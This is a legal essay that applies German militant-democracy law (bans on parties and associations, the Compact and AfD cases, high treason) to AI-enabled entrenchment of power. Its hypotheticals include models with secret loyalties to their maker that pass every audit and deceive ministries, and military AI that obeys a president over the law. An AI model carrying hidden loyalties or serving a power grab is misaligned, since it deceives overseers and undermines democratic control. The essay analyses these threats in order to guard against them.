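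Imminence would be a poor test for AI-enabled entrenchment. The judges in *Refah* could estimate how close the danger was because elections have dates and polls measure support. In the first test case, by contrast, the president's machines were still guarding the parliament building the day before they closed it. Hidden loyalties would be even harder to detect in time, because the models may behave perfectly until someone has a reason to use those loyalties. A court that waited for imminent danger might not see it until its ruling could no longer be enforced.

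### Too weak to ban, then too strong

The German court had a similar worry about parties. It reasoned in 2017 that if it had to wait for a concrete danger, a party might by then be strong enough to defy a ban. The law sets no upper limit on the strength of a party that can be banned, and a powerful party easily satisfies the potentiality requirement. In practice, though, a ban works only if police officers close the party's offices and millions of voters accept that it is gone.

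The Alternative for Germany has made this timing problem topical. Europe Elects (2025) reports that the party's supporters have reversed the NPD argument and call the party too popular to ban. The Next Move's *Democracy needs a proactive defense* attributes much the same view to many critics of a ban. A party may thus grow from harmless to too popular to ban without everyone ever agreeing that it is time to act.

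Molier and Rijpkema explain why it is hard to choose the right moment to ban a party. One reason to wait is that a weak party poses little risk to democracy. But a ban also does harm, for instance by pushing supporters underground or towards violence, and that harm grows with the party. They imagine an antidemocratic party with 15 of 100 seats and no prospect of joining a government. The risk to democracy is still too low to justify a ban, but it may already be too late to impose one without provoking a harmful reaction from the party's followers.

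There are usually some years to argue about whether a party is a serious enough threat, because it has to recruit members, build branches and win elections, and its opponents can watch it do so. Even Refah's rapid rise from 22 to 38 per cent took more than a year. Courts also need time. The Communist Party case lasted five years, and the second NPD case ran from December 2013 to January 2017.

AI could shorten the interval in several ways. Whoever controls a capable model can run as many copies as their computers allow, so a small group could acquire a large workforce without recruiting anyone. If AI automated AI research, as Forethought's scenarios assume, models could improve greatly within months. A software update could change overnight who controls an army's machines. A court might find a threat too speculative to act on in January and be unable to stop it by summer, when a case filed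 in between would still be at the stage of written submissions.

Physical equipment changes more slowly. An army has to order its robots, factories have to build them, and a large data centre takes time to construct and connect to the grid. In the first test case, the government, the legislature and the courts had three years to examine the contract. So the best opportunity to act may come when a state buys a system, long before anyone can show that its controller is dangerous. Secret loyalties offer less warning, because an institution may have installed the models years before someone alters them.

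### What votes and members would miss

Votes, members, donations and council seats measure how many people are willing to help, which makes them sensible indicators for a political party, since a party can do little without supporters. The founder who leads the company in the second test case has no members, votes or seats, and so is weaker than the NPD by these measures, but can already steer a finance ministry.

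The court's list allows for this, because judges must consider all other relevant facts and ask whether a party could succeed by means other than political debate. If a party with 5,000 members gained control of an army's AI systems, the court could still ban it despite its poor election results. It is harder to decide what should count in place of votes, for a party or for anyone else.

Computing power is the easiest to measure, because large numbers of chips are expensive and use a lot of electricity. AI law already relies on it, as in California's SB 53, but the threshold in that law identifies large models and has little to do with who controls them. A more useful measure would be how much computing power a few people could redirect to their own purposes without anyone else's agreement. Even this would make every big cloud provider look threatening, and it might miss a group that had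 stolen a powerful model and rented the machines to run it.

A second indicator is unmonitored access to the strongest models. Suppose two companies have equally good systems. In one, every use leaves a record that outside auditors can read, and the model refuses to help with a coup no matter who asks. In the other, three executives can use a version that keeps no records and refuses nothing. Only the second company has given a small group the kind of exclusive access that Forethought warns about. This indicator measures the danger more directly than computing power does, but outsiders would struggle to check it, and an administrator could change the permissions in minutes.

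AI command of armed forces is the most direct sign of a serious threat. A court could ask what share of the forces would obey one person, whether the machines refuse illegal orders, and who can install new software on them. The state has the contracts and can test the equipment, so it should be able to get much of the evidence. But a government that intends to misuse the machines also controls that evidence. And by the time the answers are alarming, very little may be left to stop the commander from succeeding.

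All of these depend on how many people could still stop the plan by refusing to take part. The NPD needed millions of voters and a coalition partner, and it had neither. The president in the first test case needs almost nobody once the machines are in place. By this measure, a company's size alone is no cause for suspicion. A huge company where several independent teams must approve any change to the electricity grid's software is less dangerous than a small supplier where one person can make the change alone.

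Such indicators would still be far more speculative than election results, which judges have long experience of interpreting. Hogan's warning about abuse therefore applies even more strongly here. A government could describe a critic's data centre as a threat to the constitution, and few judges would have the technical knowledge to contradict it. The 2017 test contains a partial safeguard, because it requires that a party both have influence and be using it against the basic order. Any version of potentiality for AI should keep that condition, because many firms will have dangerous capabilities for ordinary commercial reasons and most will never try to govern.

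### Evidence of hidden aims

If capability is not enough, someone has to prove what its holder wants. That was easy in the NPD case but would be hard here. The founder has never spoken against democracy, and the idea of staying in office may have occurred to the president only after the votes were counted.

The Federal Constitutional Court already looks beyond a party's official programme for evidence of its aims, including to the materials the party uses to train its activists. The data and instructions that engineers use to train an AI model are a close counterpart, and they are at least as revealing because they shape what the model will do. Internal messages and records of who approved a training run would help to show who was responsible. Investigators could also give a ministry's AI adviser two bills that are identical except that one would break up the adviser's maker and the other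 a competitor, and compare the advice.

A test of this kind could show a bias but not its cause, which might be an order from the founder, a rogue engineer, an intruder or an accident of training. The court's rules on supporters' conduct suggest that it would be fair to hold the founder responsible if the company's leaders ordered the loyalty, or if they knew about it and left it in place when they could have removed it. Proving either would probably take documents or a witness from inside the company. Examining the models alone would not be enough, because in the test case they pass every audit.

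Investigators would also have to avoid provoking the behaviour they were looking for. In party cases, the court generally refuses to attribute conduct to a party if state agents provoked it, and the same caution makes sense for AI. If a tester tells a model to act as its maker's loyal servant and the model does so, that is no evidence against the maker. It would mean much more if the model favoured the founder without being told to, for different customers and in successive versions. That pattern would also suggest the sustained effort that the court calls systematic.

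Some conduct may be evidence of both a group's aims and its possible success. When a party uses force, the court infers that the party rejects the state's monopoly on force, and it also treats the violence as a sign of possible success. Deliberately concealing a loyalty in the AI models that an army or ministry relies on could reasonably be treated as evidence of both. Companies have many legitimate secrets, but it is hard to think of a legitimate reason to deceive a government about whom its systems serve.

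The elected majority hides much less. Its laws are public and its strength is not in doubt, so the dispute would be about its purpose. The best evidence might be what its leaders asked the software to do. They would have an innocent explanation if they had asked for compact constituencies of equal size and the result happened to favour them, but not if they had asked for boundaries that would keep them in office with 45 per cent of the vote. A court would need the records of those requests, which the party would have a strong reason to delete.

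Better evidence would not help in the president's case, at least before the election. The contract openly puts presidential orders first, but nobody can prove an intention that does not yet exist. Under the German test there would be no "seeking", however many machines the president commanded. It would be safer to prohibit the arrangement itself. A rule that military AI must refuse illegal orders, whoever gives them, would apply from the day of purchase and would not depend on anyone's motives.

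## Whom the law can reach: associations, companies, individuals and officials

Only one of the three test cases involves a political party. The president relies on a defence contract and the founder on a company, so a party ban would not apply to either. German law has other measures for such people. Interior ministries can ban associations and some companies, the Federal Constitutional Court can withdraw basic rights from individuals, disciplinary law can remove disloyal officials, and the criminal courts can punish high treason. Someone who used AI carefully could avoid most of these measures.

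### Banning associations and companies

The Associations Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Gesetz zur Regelung des öffentlichen Vereinsrechts (Vereinsgesetz)*, 1964) sets out how the state enforces Article 9(2), which bans criminal and unconstitutional associations. The Act defines an association, whatever its legal form, as any group of people or legal entities that have voluntarily joined together for some length of time and for a common purpose, and have submitted to organised decision-making. It does not cover political parties or parliamentary groups.

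Ministers order these bans, and judges come in only afterwards. According to BMI's *The Law governing Private Associations*, a guide from the federal interior ministry, a state's interior ministry can ban a group that operates only in that state, and the federal ministry can ban one that operates in several. The ban takes effect once the ministry has served it, and the association can then go to court. (Parties are better protected, because party privilege shields them until the Federal Constitutional Court has ruled.)

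A ban dissolves the association, and the state usually confiscates everything it owns. The ministry seizes the assets, which stops the association from selling them, and may appoint administrators who follow the ministry's instructions. When the ban becomes final, the assets go to the federal or a state government, which pays the creditors and must spend the rest on charitable purposes. The ministry can also take property that outsiders lent to the association to further its unconstitutional aims. Transfers made in the six months before the ban are ineffective against the government if the association meant to hide assets and the recipient knew it. Anyone who founds a successor organisation faces prosecution.

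Section 17 extends the Act to commercial companies, including public and private limited companies, but on narrower grounds. The ministry can ban a club for almost any criminal purpose, but fraud or illegal data collection would not be enough to ban a company. It can ban a company only if the company opposes the constitutional order or international understanding, incites hatred, or breaks certain other criminal laws, mainly those that protect the state, or if it belongs to or replaces a group banned on one of these grounds.

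Many leading AI companies have their headquarters outside Germany. The Act covers associations based abroad if their organisation or activity extends to Germany, and the ministry has wider grounds for a ban when most of the members or leaders are from outside the EU. One of those grounds is endangering the formation of political will in Germany, which seems to fit the founder's case. It is doubtful, though, that a court would apply it to a foreign corporation, because section 17 carefully limits the grounds for banning companies. The ministry's example of a ban on a foreign group is a Dutch motorcycle gang. A German ban would also not apply to data centres in Virginia.

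### The Compact case

Compact-Magazin GmbH, a private limited company founded in 2010, publishes a far-right monthly with a print run of 40,000. Its online news programme has attracted up to 460,000 clicks per video. The company also organises rallies and campaigns, and in 2024 it toured several states with a mobile stage that the Alternative for Germany used for election events. In July 2024 the federal interior ministry banned the company and its film subsidiary without first hearing them, because it feared they would hide evidence and money. Four weeks later the Federal Administrative Court in Leipzig suspended the ban, with some conditions, and in June 2025 the court annulled it.

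The ministry won nearly every argument but lost the last one. In its press release, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht (2025) explained that section 17 expressly covers private limited companies and that publishers are not exempt, since the federal power to regulate associations is "blind" to an organisation's purpose. The court identified the real association behind the company as a circle around the editor-in-chief, Jürgen Elsässer, which included his wife and several employees. The full judgment, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *Urteil des 6. Senats vom 24. Juni 2025* (2025), records that Elsässer called himself a "dictator" at the hearing. That did not help him, because the court accepts obedience to a leader as organised decision-making and requires neither statutes nor formal membership.

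This circle had adopted the "remigration" plans of Martin Sellner, a leading figure in the far-right Identitarian movement. The court found that the plans, which treat German citizens with a migrant background as second-class, were incompatible with dignity and democracy. It also found that the circle was directed against the constitutional order, because it was working to put its ideas into practice. Elsässer had declared that the aim was to overthrow "the regime". The threshold for banning an association is lower than for banning a party. The ministry has to show that the association takes a militant and aggressive stance against the core of the constitution, but not that it poses a concrete danger or even has a realistic chance of success.

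The ban on Compact failed on proportionality. An association that meets the test for a ban must be banned, as a party must, so the judges build proportionality into the test by asking whether the unconstitutional activity shapes the association as a whole. They judge how important that activity is to the association rather than counting articles. The court read ambiguous statements in their lawful sense wherever it could, and so treated most of the ministry's evidence as harsh but permissible criticism of government policy. Much of the magazine dealt with other subjects, such as the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, and some of the reporting was neutral. Above all, Compact had spread its hostile ideas mainly through the press and at events, and the Basic Law protects freedom of speech even for the enemies of freedom.

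Verfassungsblog's *Ist das Presse oder kann das weg?* (2025) argues that the court could probably have upheld the ban if it had built free speech more consistently into the law on associations. A test based on what "shapes" an organisation gives judges a lot of discretion, and a ministry planning a ban can't easily predict whether its evidence will be enough.

### An AI company with mostly lawful business

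The founder and the handful of engineers who build the secret loyalty would fit the court's idea of an association quite well. A tacit agreement is enough to form one, and the engineers do what the founder wants. Employees who know nothing of the plan would not be members. But an association needs more than one person, and software cannot be a member, so if the founder had already replaced the engineers with AI systems, there might be no association left to ban.

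Secrecy is a further difficulty because the court looks for a militant stance towards the outside world, and the founder has never shown one. Elsässer, by contrast, announced his intentions in his own publications. But the court is also concerned with groups that set out to put unconstitutional aims into practice or continually undermine the constitutional order, and training a ministry's advisers to deceive it is a fair example of undermining. The better view is that an association cannot escape a ban by hiding what it does. The founder's lawyers would contest this, with some support from Compact, where the judges relied heavily on the circle's public statements.

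Even if 99 per cent of the company's revenue came from honest products such as translation and customer service, that share would not decide the case, because the Compact test is not quantitative. The company also could not use press freedom, Compact's best defence, because a hidden instruction in a model contributes nothing to public debate. It would have to rely on its property rights and its freedom to do business, which weigh less than press freedom in a case about democracy. In the court's view, Compact's harmless articles also made the hostile ones less dangerous, because they gave readers a range of subjects and opinions. By contrast, an AI company's harmless products would make the hidden instruction more dangerous, because their quality is why ministries, banks and the army install the models.

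The company could reasonably argue that a project known to five engineers cannot shape a business with thousands of staff and millions of customers. A court might well agree if only one product for one ministry had the loyalty. The argument would be much harder to accept if every model had the loyalty and the founder had organised the company's security and audits around hiding it.

Winning the case could then create a worse problem. The ministry would have to dissolve a company that keeps the banks and the electricity grid running. It could appoint administrators to avoid a collapse, but they would take instructions from the ministry, so for a time the interior minister would control the models inside the grid, the banks and the army. If engineers can redirect the models' hidden loyalty, the remedy would give the government the means to entrench itself. The Act contains no safeguard against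 this. When parliament passed it in 1964, the official explanation of the bill gave publishing and printing firms as examples, and taking over firms like those would not give a minister control of the army.

The powers over assets also depend on the assets staying where they are. The ministry can lock a warehouse or freeze a bank account, but an employee can copy a model to a server abroad before officials arrive. That risk is a reason to ban such a company without a prior hearing, as the ministry did with Compact, though even a surprise raid would not find copies that the founder had made months earlier.

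### Forfeiture of basic rights

After an association ban, the people behind the group may join together again for other purposes, whereas forfeiture under Article 18 applies to the individual. Compact argued that the state should have tried forfeiture first, but the Bundesverwaltungsgericht replied that the two instruments have different conditions and effects, and that neither takes priority. Only the Federal Constitutional Court can order forfeiture, at the request of the Bundestag, the federal government or a state government. The person can then no longer invoke the forfeited rights. The court may set a time limit of at least a year, and for the same period it may take away the rights to vote, stand for election and hold public office.

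No application for forfeiture has ever succeeded. The federal government has made four, and the court rejected them all: against Otto Ernst Remer, a leader of the Socialist Reich Party, in 1960; against Gerhard Frey, who published a far-right newspaper, in 1974; and against two neo-Nazis, Thomas Dienel and Heinz Reisz, in 1996. Forfeiture is meant to prevent future danger, not to punish past conduct, and the government could not show enough danger. By the time the court ruled on Remer, his case had been pending for eight years and his party had been banned for slightly longer. Criminal courts had already suspended Dienel's and Reisz's sentences, expecting them to behave better. A lone extremist rarely threatens a state, and if he has an organisation behind him, banning it is usually quicker than seeking forfeiture.

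AI could make Article 18 more relevant, because one person with enough computing power might be dangerous without any followers. However, the only rights a person can forfeit under it are freedom of expression, teaching, assembly and association, the privacy of communications, property and asylum. The list omits freedom of occupation and freedom of research, the freedoms that someone who trains and sells AI models mostly uses. A court might be persuaded that the founder had abused the right to property, since the founder's shares and computers are property. But forfeiting that right, which Article 14 protects, would not stop the models in the finance ministry from favouring the founder.

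Forfeiture makes little sense against the president, because signing a defence contract and commanding an army are powers of office, not basic rights that can be forfeited. The court can also bar someone from office, which looks more promising, but only if that person has forfeited a basic right.

The United States has a more direct rule in Section 3 of the Fourteenth Amendment, which bars people from office if they took an oath to support the constitution and then engaged in insurrection. Colorado's supreme court applied it to Donald Trump, but the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Anderson* (2024) that states cannot enforce it against federal candidates without authorisation from Congress, as Verfassungsblog's *Defending Democracy Against Itself* (2026) recounts. The rule is therefore unlikely to stop a candidate whose party controls Congress.

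### Officials, soldiers and their replacements

Federal law requires German civil servants to affirm the free democratic basic order in all their conduct and to stand up for its preservation, and soldiers have a similar duty. The Federal Constitutional Court held in 1975 that a cool, formally correct attitude is not enough. The European Court of Human Rights set a limit in 1995, ruling in *Vogt v Germany* that Lower Saxony had violated a schoolteacher's rights by dismissing her for her work in the German Communist Party. Since April 2024, federal authorities have been able to dismiss disloyal civil servants by their own order, subject to court review. Before that, they had to sue first.

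The duty is useful against a president who needs people to carry out orders. Procurement officers who see that a contract places presidential orders above the law have a duty to object, and the state can discipline them if they help to hide the problem. Soldiers must refuse certain unlawful orders. But the duty binds only human beings, and a president who replaces the troops with machines removes the soldiers who took the oath.

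Article 33(4) of the Basic Law is an obstacle, at least on paper, to an army made up mostly of machines. It requires the state, as a rule, to entrust the regular exercise of sovereign authority to members of the public service who stand in a relationship of service and loyalty. The government's lawyers would reply that the machines are equipment, like rifles, and that the officers who command them are still loyal public servants. That is a fair description of a drone with a human operator, but not of a force that takes orders straight from the president, with no officer in a position to refuse. The drafters of Article 33(4) did not have robots in mind, and the words "as a rule" leave room for exceptions. Even so, the article offers AI law the sensible principle that a machine that takes over the work of an official who owed loyalty to the constitution should have to meet an equivalent requirement.

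The chancellor and the ministers are not civil servants and have no legal duty of loyalty comparable to, for example, a tax inspector's. They swear an oath, but no disciplinary tribunal can remove them for breaking it. Parliament can vote the chancellor out by electing a successor. The Federal Constitutional Court can remove the federal president, whose office is largely ceremonial, for a deliberate breach of the Basic Law, but it has no such power over the chancellor, who runs the government.

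Private suppliers are outside the system as well. The founder's engineers may write the software a minister relies on every day, but they owe the state only what the contract says. One person can also hold private and public power at once. *Alternatives to Liberal Democracy and the Role of AI* (Fink-Hafner, 2025) describes how Elon Musk's private and public roles converged when President Trump put him in charge of the Department of Government Efficiency while he was still running several technology companies. Fink-Hafner sees this as part of a wider ideological attack on liberal democracy, which is a contested reading. Whether or not that reading is right, if a German government brought the founder in as an unpaid adviser, he or she could influence policy from inside a ministry without becoming a civil servant.

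### High treason and the requirement of force

Criminal law applies to everyone, including presidents and founders. High treason is the most serious crime against the constitutional order, but the German criminal code limits it to attacks that use force or the threat of force. The table shows the basic form of high treason and four related offences.

| Offence | Conduct | Usual prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
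| High treason (section 81) | Using force, or threatening it, to change the constitutional order or impair the existence of the Federal Republic | Life, or at least ten years |
| Preparing high treason (section 83) | Preparing a specific act of high treason | One to ten years |
| Sabotage against the constitution (section 88) | Disrupting services such as power, water or communications in support of efforts against the state or constitutional principles | Up to five years, or a fine |
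| Coercing a constitutional body (section 105) | Using force, or threatening it, to make a parliament, government or constitutional court act in a certain way | One to ten years |
| Coercing a member of such a body (section 106) | Using force, or threatening serious harm, for the same purpose | Three months to five years |

The president commits high treason on the day the machines close parliament because, although nobody gets hurt, armed machines at the door are a threat of force. For the three years before that, the president has probably committed no crime, because the crime of preparing high treason requires a specific plan and the president may not have had one. Once there is a crime to prosecute, the police would have to get past the machines to arrest the president.

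The founder uses deception, which is not force. The offence of coercing individual ministers comes closer to covering this conduct, because a threat of serious harm is enough. If the founder had threatened to publish the minister's private messages unless the minister dropped the bill, that would probably be a crime under section 106. In the test case, however, the messages appear without any such threat. Other ministers will see that the same could happen to them, so nobody has to threaten them either. Prosecutors could still pursue whoever obtained the messages, but for a data offence, not for an attack on the constitution.

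Suppose the founder openly threatens to cut off the electricity grid. In a 1983 case about protests against a new runway at Frankfurt Airport, the Federal Court of Justice held that violent pressure counts as coercion of a government only if it is so strong that a responsible government could feel compelled to give in to prevent serious harm. A national blackout would meet that standard, but it is less clear that a supplier uses force by stopping supply, especially if its contract allows it to. Section 88 avoids this problem because it does not mention force. The principles it protects also expressly include the possibility of replacing the government. But it applies only to someone who intends to work against the state or those principles, and the founder would say that the company was only defending itself against a break-up. The maximum sentence is also modest for someone who can turn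 off a country's power.

The elected majority commits none of these crimes, because it passes its laws by the correct procedure and threatens nobody. There is good reason to require force, since without that requirement a government could prosecute its opponents for proposing radical constitutional change. But the requirement also protects officeholders who make such changes through a series of individually defensible statutes.

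### Attackers who already govern

Many scholars see militant democracy as a defence against challengers, so these gaps would not surprise them. *Thinking EU Militant Democracy beyond the Challenge of Backsliding Member States* (Feisel 2022) describes a disagreement about when that defence comes too late. Some would say it is too late once antidemocratic actors have reached the centre of the state's institutions, others only once those actors also have real influence over decisions.

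Klafki, in *Resilienz des Grundgesetzes im Zeitalter des Populismus*, calls militant democracy's weapons blunt against authoritarian populists. In Poland, Hungary and Turkey, such parties won a majority and then attacked the institutions that could block them, starting with the courts. A liberal constitution can't simply outlaw populism, because the law has to stay neutral between political opinions. *Parties versus Democracy* argues that parties between the centre and the extreme, which it calls the "far-right lite", are a much greater threat than openly antidemocratic fringe parties such as the NPD, and harder to deal with under existing law.

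In Germany, a government that has decided to entrench itself controls the start of most proceedings that could stop it. The federal interior minister orders bans on associations that operate across the country. The federal government can apply for forfeiture of basic rights, and the chief federal prosecutor, who handles high treason, answers to the justice minister. Ministries discipline their own staff. State governments provide some counterweight because they can also apply for forfeiture, but a state interior ministry cannot ban a company that operates nationwide.

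A private company can escape the law without holding office. If the founder's models help ministers to win elections, the interior minister has several reasons not to look for a hidden loyalty in them, so the government protects the company. The law can't reach the government either, because it has used no force and belongs to no association that the ministry could ban.

There is a good argument that the doctrine does not serve incumbents alone. OUPblog, the blog of Oxford University Press, counts unamendable rights and strong constitutional courts among the tools of militant democracy, and these courts exist partly to check abuses by the executive. *Anti-democrats should be prevented from obtaining power*, published by twentyfourtwo, lists three safeguards named by the political theorist Benjamin Schupmann: unamendable clauses that put basic rights first, limits on the political rights of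 parties that threaten those rights, and a constitutional court independent of parliament and government. On this view, only the limits on parties are aimed mainly at challengers.

The wider view is right about the Basic Law, and it matters most for the elected majority. The Federal Constitutional Court could strike down that majority's laws one by one, or hold that an amendment making the government irremovable violated the eternity clause. It would not have to find force, secret association or hostile speech to do either. But it can act this way only while its judges are independent and the government obeys them. The elected majority has spent six years choosing the judges, and the president ignores the ruling.

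Klafki therefore recommended modest amendments to protect the court itself. Parliament adopted some in December 2024, when it amended the Basic Law to include the judges' twelve-year terms, the ban on their re-election and the binding force of the court's decisions. It left the two-thirds majority requirement for electing judges in an ordinary statute, which a simple majority can change.

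## Who may act and who decides: the case of the Alternative for Germany

Independent judges cannot act until someone brings them a case. In Germany, only the Bundestag, the Bundesrat and the federal government may ask the Federal Constitutional Court to ban a party that operates nationwide. All three have hesitated for years over whether to seek a ban on the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party founded in 2013. None of them had applied by 8 December 2026, when an AfD politician became premier of Saxony-Anhalt.

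### How a ban case begins

The Bundestag decides by majority vote whether to apply for a ban, and the federal government decides by cabinet decision. In the Bundesrat, each of the sixteen states casts between three and six votes as a block, and an application needs 35 of the 69 votes. A state government can apply on its own, but only against a party confined to its territory. The court then hears the party's response and checks whether the application has enough substance to justify a full trial. Six of the eight judges on the panel must agree to a ban, whereas most cases need only a simple majority. The court has banned only two parties in 75 years, according to Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026).

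Nobody can force the three bodies to apply for a ban, and a party cannot demand a trial to clear its name. In 2012 the NPD asked the court to declare that the party was not unconstitutional, and the judges rejected the request the following year. A party can therefore remain under accusation for a decade without any court ruling on whether the accusation is true.

Party privilege protects an accused party until the court rules. The interior minister who closed the publisher Compact overnight could not have done the same to the AfD. Authorities must let a party campaign, hire public halls on the same terms as its competitors and take up the seats it wins, however hostile to the constitution they think it is. This is because ministers belong to parties themselves, and a minister with the power to close a rival party would have an obvious interest in using it.

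The privilege does not stop the intelligence services from watching a party. In Germany these services also publish how they classify a party, and the party can lose votes and members as a result. The AfD argues that such a classification is an attack on its existence and that only the Federal Constitutional Court may judge the party. So far the courts have accepted these classifications in principle, and have argued about how much evidence each one requires.

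### How informants ended the first NPD case

All three bodies applied for a ban on the NPD in 2001. Early the next year, the court cancelled the hearings after learning that a party official whom the applicants had quoted as evidence had worked as an informant for an intelligence service. Informants held up to about 15 per cent of the seats on the party's federal and state executive committees.

In March 2003 three of the seven judges hearing the case concluded that it could not continue. Informants in the party's leadership could influence its decisions and tell the state how the party planned to defend itself. The quotations were also a problem, because no one could be sure which expressed the party's own views and which came from people the state was paying. The other four judges wanted to go on, but any ruling against the party needed six votes, so the court closed the case without deciding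 whether the NPD was unconstitutional.

The next attempt came ten years later, in December 2013, when the Bundesrat applied for a ban alone after the federal government and the Bundestag had declined to join it. This time the states had first withdrawn their informants from the party's leadership, and the judges accepted their assurances that they had done so. A fair trial thus requires the state to give up its best sources shortly before it needs them.

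The AfD has already made the same objection in a lower court. VG Köln's *Verfassungsschutz darf Alternative für Deutschland vorläufig nicht als gesichert extremistische Bestrebung einstufen* (2026) records that the party cited a statement by Brandenburg's interior minister that the AfD and its youth wing contained a double-digit number of informants. The party also complained of countless "digital agents" and wanted the ban on informants to cover leaders' assistants and press officers as well as leaders. Applicants who relied on internal party chats would have to show that no state employee had written them, which is harder than proving that a committee of twelve contains no informant.

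### The 2025 classification and the Cologne order

The federal domestic intelligence service has escalated its classification of the AfD in steps. In 2019 it announced that it was examining the party, and the Cologne administrative court soon barred it from saying so publicly. In 2021 it moved to treat the AfD as a "suspected case", and the party challenged this without success. On 2 May 2025, after a review of about three years, it announced that it had classified the whole party as "confirmed right-wing extremist".

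The service based this mainly on its conclusion that the AfD defines the German people by ethnic descent and does not regard German citizens with roots in mainly Muslim countries as equal members. It also cited the party's continual agitation against refugees and migrants, with terms such as "knife migrants". The AfD replied that it accepts all German citizens, that "remigration" means only the lawful return of foreigners who have to leave, and that politicians in the Christian Democratic parties say comparable things. The party also listed small mistakes in the service's assessment, including a local branch in Munich that it says does not exist, and argued that these cast doubt on the rest.

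On 26 February 2026 the Cologne court ordered the service to stop classifying, observing or treating the AfD as confirmed extremist until the court rules on the main case. The service also had to delete its announcement and faces a fine of up to €10,000 for each breach. Reuters' *German court grants injunction to AfD party* (2026) quotes the judges as saying they had carried out only a summary examination. On that basis, they could not currently establish that anti-constitutional efforts dominated the party as a whole. AFP's *German court rules spy service may not label AfD ‘extremist’ for now* (2026) reports that they did find such efforts inside the party.

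Both sides have sometimes overstated the order's scope. It did not clear the AfD, and it left the older "suspected case" label in place. Nor did it concern a ban, which has a different and stricter test. But it still matters for a ban, because an applicant would have to attribute unconstitutional aims to the party itself and not just to some of its politicians. The service failed to persuade the judges on a similar point.

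Courts elsewhere have been less favourable to the party. In June 2026 a court in Hanover refused to suspend Lower Saxony's decision to place the AfD's state branch in a higher category of observation. The state's interior ministry announced that it could now use more intrusive methods (Niedersächsisches Innenministerium, 2026). In the same month Bavaria's highest administrative court confirmed that the state's intelligence service may observe the AfD (Bayerischer Verwaltungsgerichtshof, *AfD darf vom bayerischen Verfassungsschutz beobachtet werden*, 2026). These rulings concerned different branches, legal categories and case files, so they don't contradict the Cologne order, but they make it hard to predict what the judges in Karlsruhe would decide.

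### Three million data points

The most detailed case for a ban comes from outside the state. In June 2026 the Society for Civil Rights (Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte), a German organisation that brings court cases on basic rights, published a legal report on the whole party. According to *After a year-long review, our findings are in*, eight specialists in constitutional law, right-wing extremism and data analysis spent more than 13 months collecting and assessing over three million data points, and applied the standards from the court's earlier ban cases. About 20,000 private donors paid for the work.

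The team used only public sources. This avoids most of the trouble that sank the first NPD case, because a speech by a party leader on a public stage is evidence whether or not an informant was in the room. (If the speaker was the informant, the problem returns.)

The Society concluded that the AfD holds a racist worldview and works systematically to undermine the basic order. It found that the party already intimidates political opponents and breaches democracy by intending to use criminal law to suppress them. It found that an AfD government would violate the dignity of Muslims, Germans with a migrant background, asylum seekers, and trans and non-binary people. It also found that the party has the means to carry out its aims, which meets the potentiality requirement. It believed a ban would in all likelihood succeed.

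Christoph Möllers, who had represented the Bundesrat in the second NPD case, and Sophie Schönberger, both professors of constitutional law, reviewed the work and confirmed its method, rigour and openness to a different result. Their approval is valuable, but it does not show that six judges would agree with the outcome. The size of the collection also proves less than it seems to, since most of the ministry's evidence against Compact did not hold up in court. The AfD has not yet had to contest this material, but it would do so item by item.

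### A state government before an application

In Saxony-Anhalt's election on 6 September 2026, the AfD won 43.8 per cent of the vote and 39 of 83 seats. Its candidate for premier, Ulrich Siegmund, needed 42 votes in the state parliament. He received 41 in the first round on 8 December and 44 in the second, according to Xinhua's *AfD wins first German state premiership in Saxony-Anhalt* (2026). At least five members of other parties must have voted for him, but the ballot was secret, so nobody knows who they were. He is the first far-right politician to lead a German state since the Second World War. His government will need votes from other parties to pass any law.

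The result changes the position of a possible applicant in two ways. Saxony-Anhalt's government casts four votes in the Bundesrat, so the party now has a small share in one of the bodies that could apply against it. The state's intelligence service, which has classified the AfD's local branch as confirmed extremist, is part of the interior ministry, so it now answers to the party it was watching.

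On the day Siegmund took office, ten of the sixteen states confirmed that they wanted a joint working group with the federal government. A week earlier, the interior ministers of all the states had failed to agree on a similar plan. According to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Mehrere Bundesländer wollen Aussichten für AfD-Verbot prüfen*, the group would collect the evidence and examine both a ban and the milder option of excluding the party from state funding. The Bundesrat is due to consider the motion for the group on 18 December 2026. The ten states hold 42 votes and need 35, but they have agreed only to examine a ban, not to apply for one.

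The working group is supposed to report by November 2027. If the Bundesrat applied at once and the case took as long as the second NPD case, a judgment would come around the end of 2030, after the federal election due in 2029. The title of Märkische Oderzeitung's *AfD-Parteichefin Alice Weidel rechnet 2027 mit Verbotsantrag* (2026) indicates that Weidel, the AfD's co-leader, expects an application in 2027.

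### Arguments about whether to apply

Supporters of an application think delay is the greater danger. The lawyers who signed the open letter of August 2026 spoke of a "duty to prevent our constitution from suffering serious damage", in the translation in the International Bar Association's *Germany reckons with constitutional power to ban parties following AfD election victory*. Tim Klüssendorf, general secretary of the Social Democrats, warned that the AfD may one day sweep away anyone who expects to beat it with arguments alone. Cem Özdemir, the Green premier of Baden-Württemberg, argued more modestly that because the constitution provides for party bans, politicians have a responsibility to check seriously whether the conditions are met.

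Three days after the September election, Chancellor Friedrich Merz spoke of a "very high hurdle" to a ban, according to ntv's *Merz äußert sich zur Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026). dpa-AFX's *Merz* (2026) reports that he doubted an application would succeed and said a ban would not solve the problem. Hans-Jürgen Papier, a former president of the Federal Constitutional Court, has also urged caution. Thorsten Frei, who leads the Christian Democrats in the Bundestag, fears that a well-meant application could have the opposite of its intended effect. If the case failed, the AfD could campaign as a party that the country's highest court had refused to ban.

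Boris Rhein, the premier of Hesse, wants to wait for the Cologne court, which begins its main hearings in March 2027. Waiting makes sense if the aim is to learn how judges react to the evidence. The Cologne case is a less convincing reason to do nothing in the meantime, because the judges there have to decide only whether one agency may use one label, and an application to the Federal Constitutional Court could draw on far more material than that agency's file.

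Hendrik Wüst, the premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, supports the working group but says that a ban cannot be the answer to the election of an AfD premier. He is right that it would look terrible. But his objection is strong largely because those who could have applied earlier hesitated. An application in 2024 could not have been called a response to Siegmund's victory. Applicants also lack majority support. An INSA poll in late May 2026, cited in Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*, found 47 per cent against a ban, 38 per cent in favour and 15 per cent undecided.

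Merz has made clear that he would enforce the Basic Law in Saxony-Anhalt by compulsion if necessary, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Union droht der AfD mit den schärfsten Schwertern* (2026). Article 37 lets the federal government, with the Bundesrat's consent, force a state to carry out its duties under federal law. No government has ever used it. Its advantage is that it responds to what a state government does in office, without requiring proof of what its party wants. But it works only because the federal government is above the state, and Germany has no comparable authority above the federal government.

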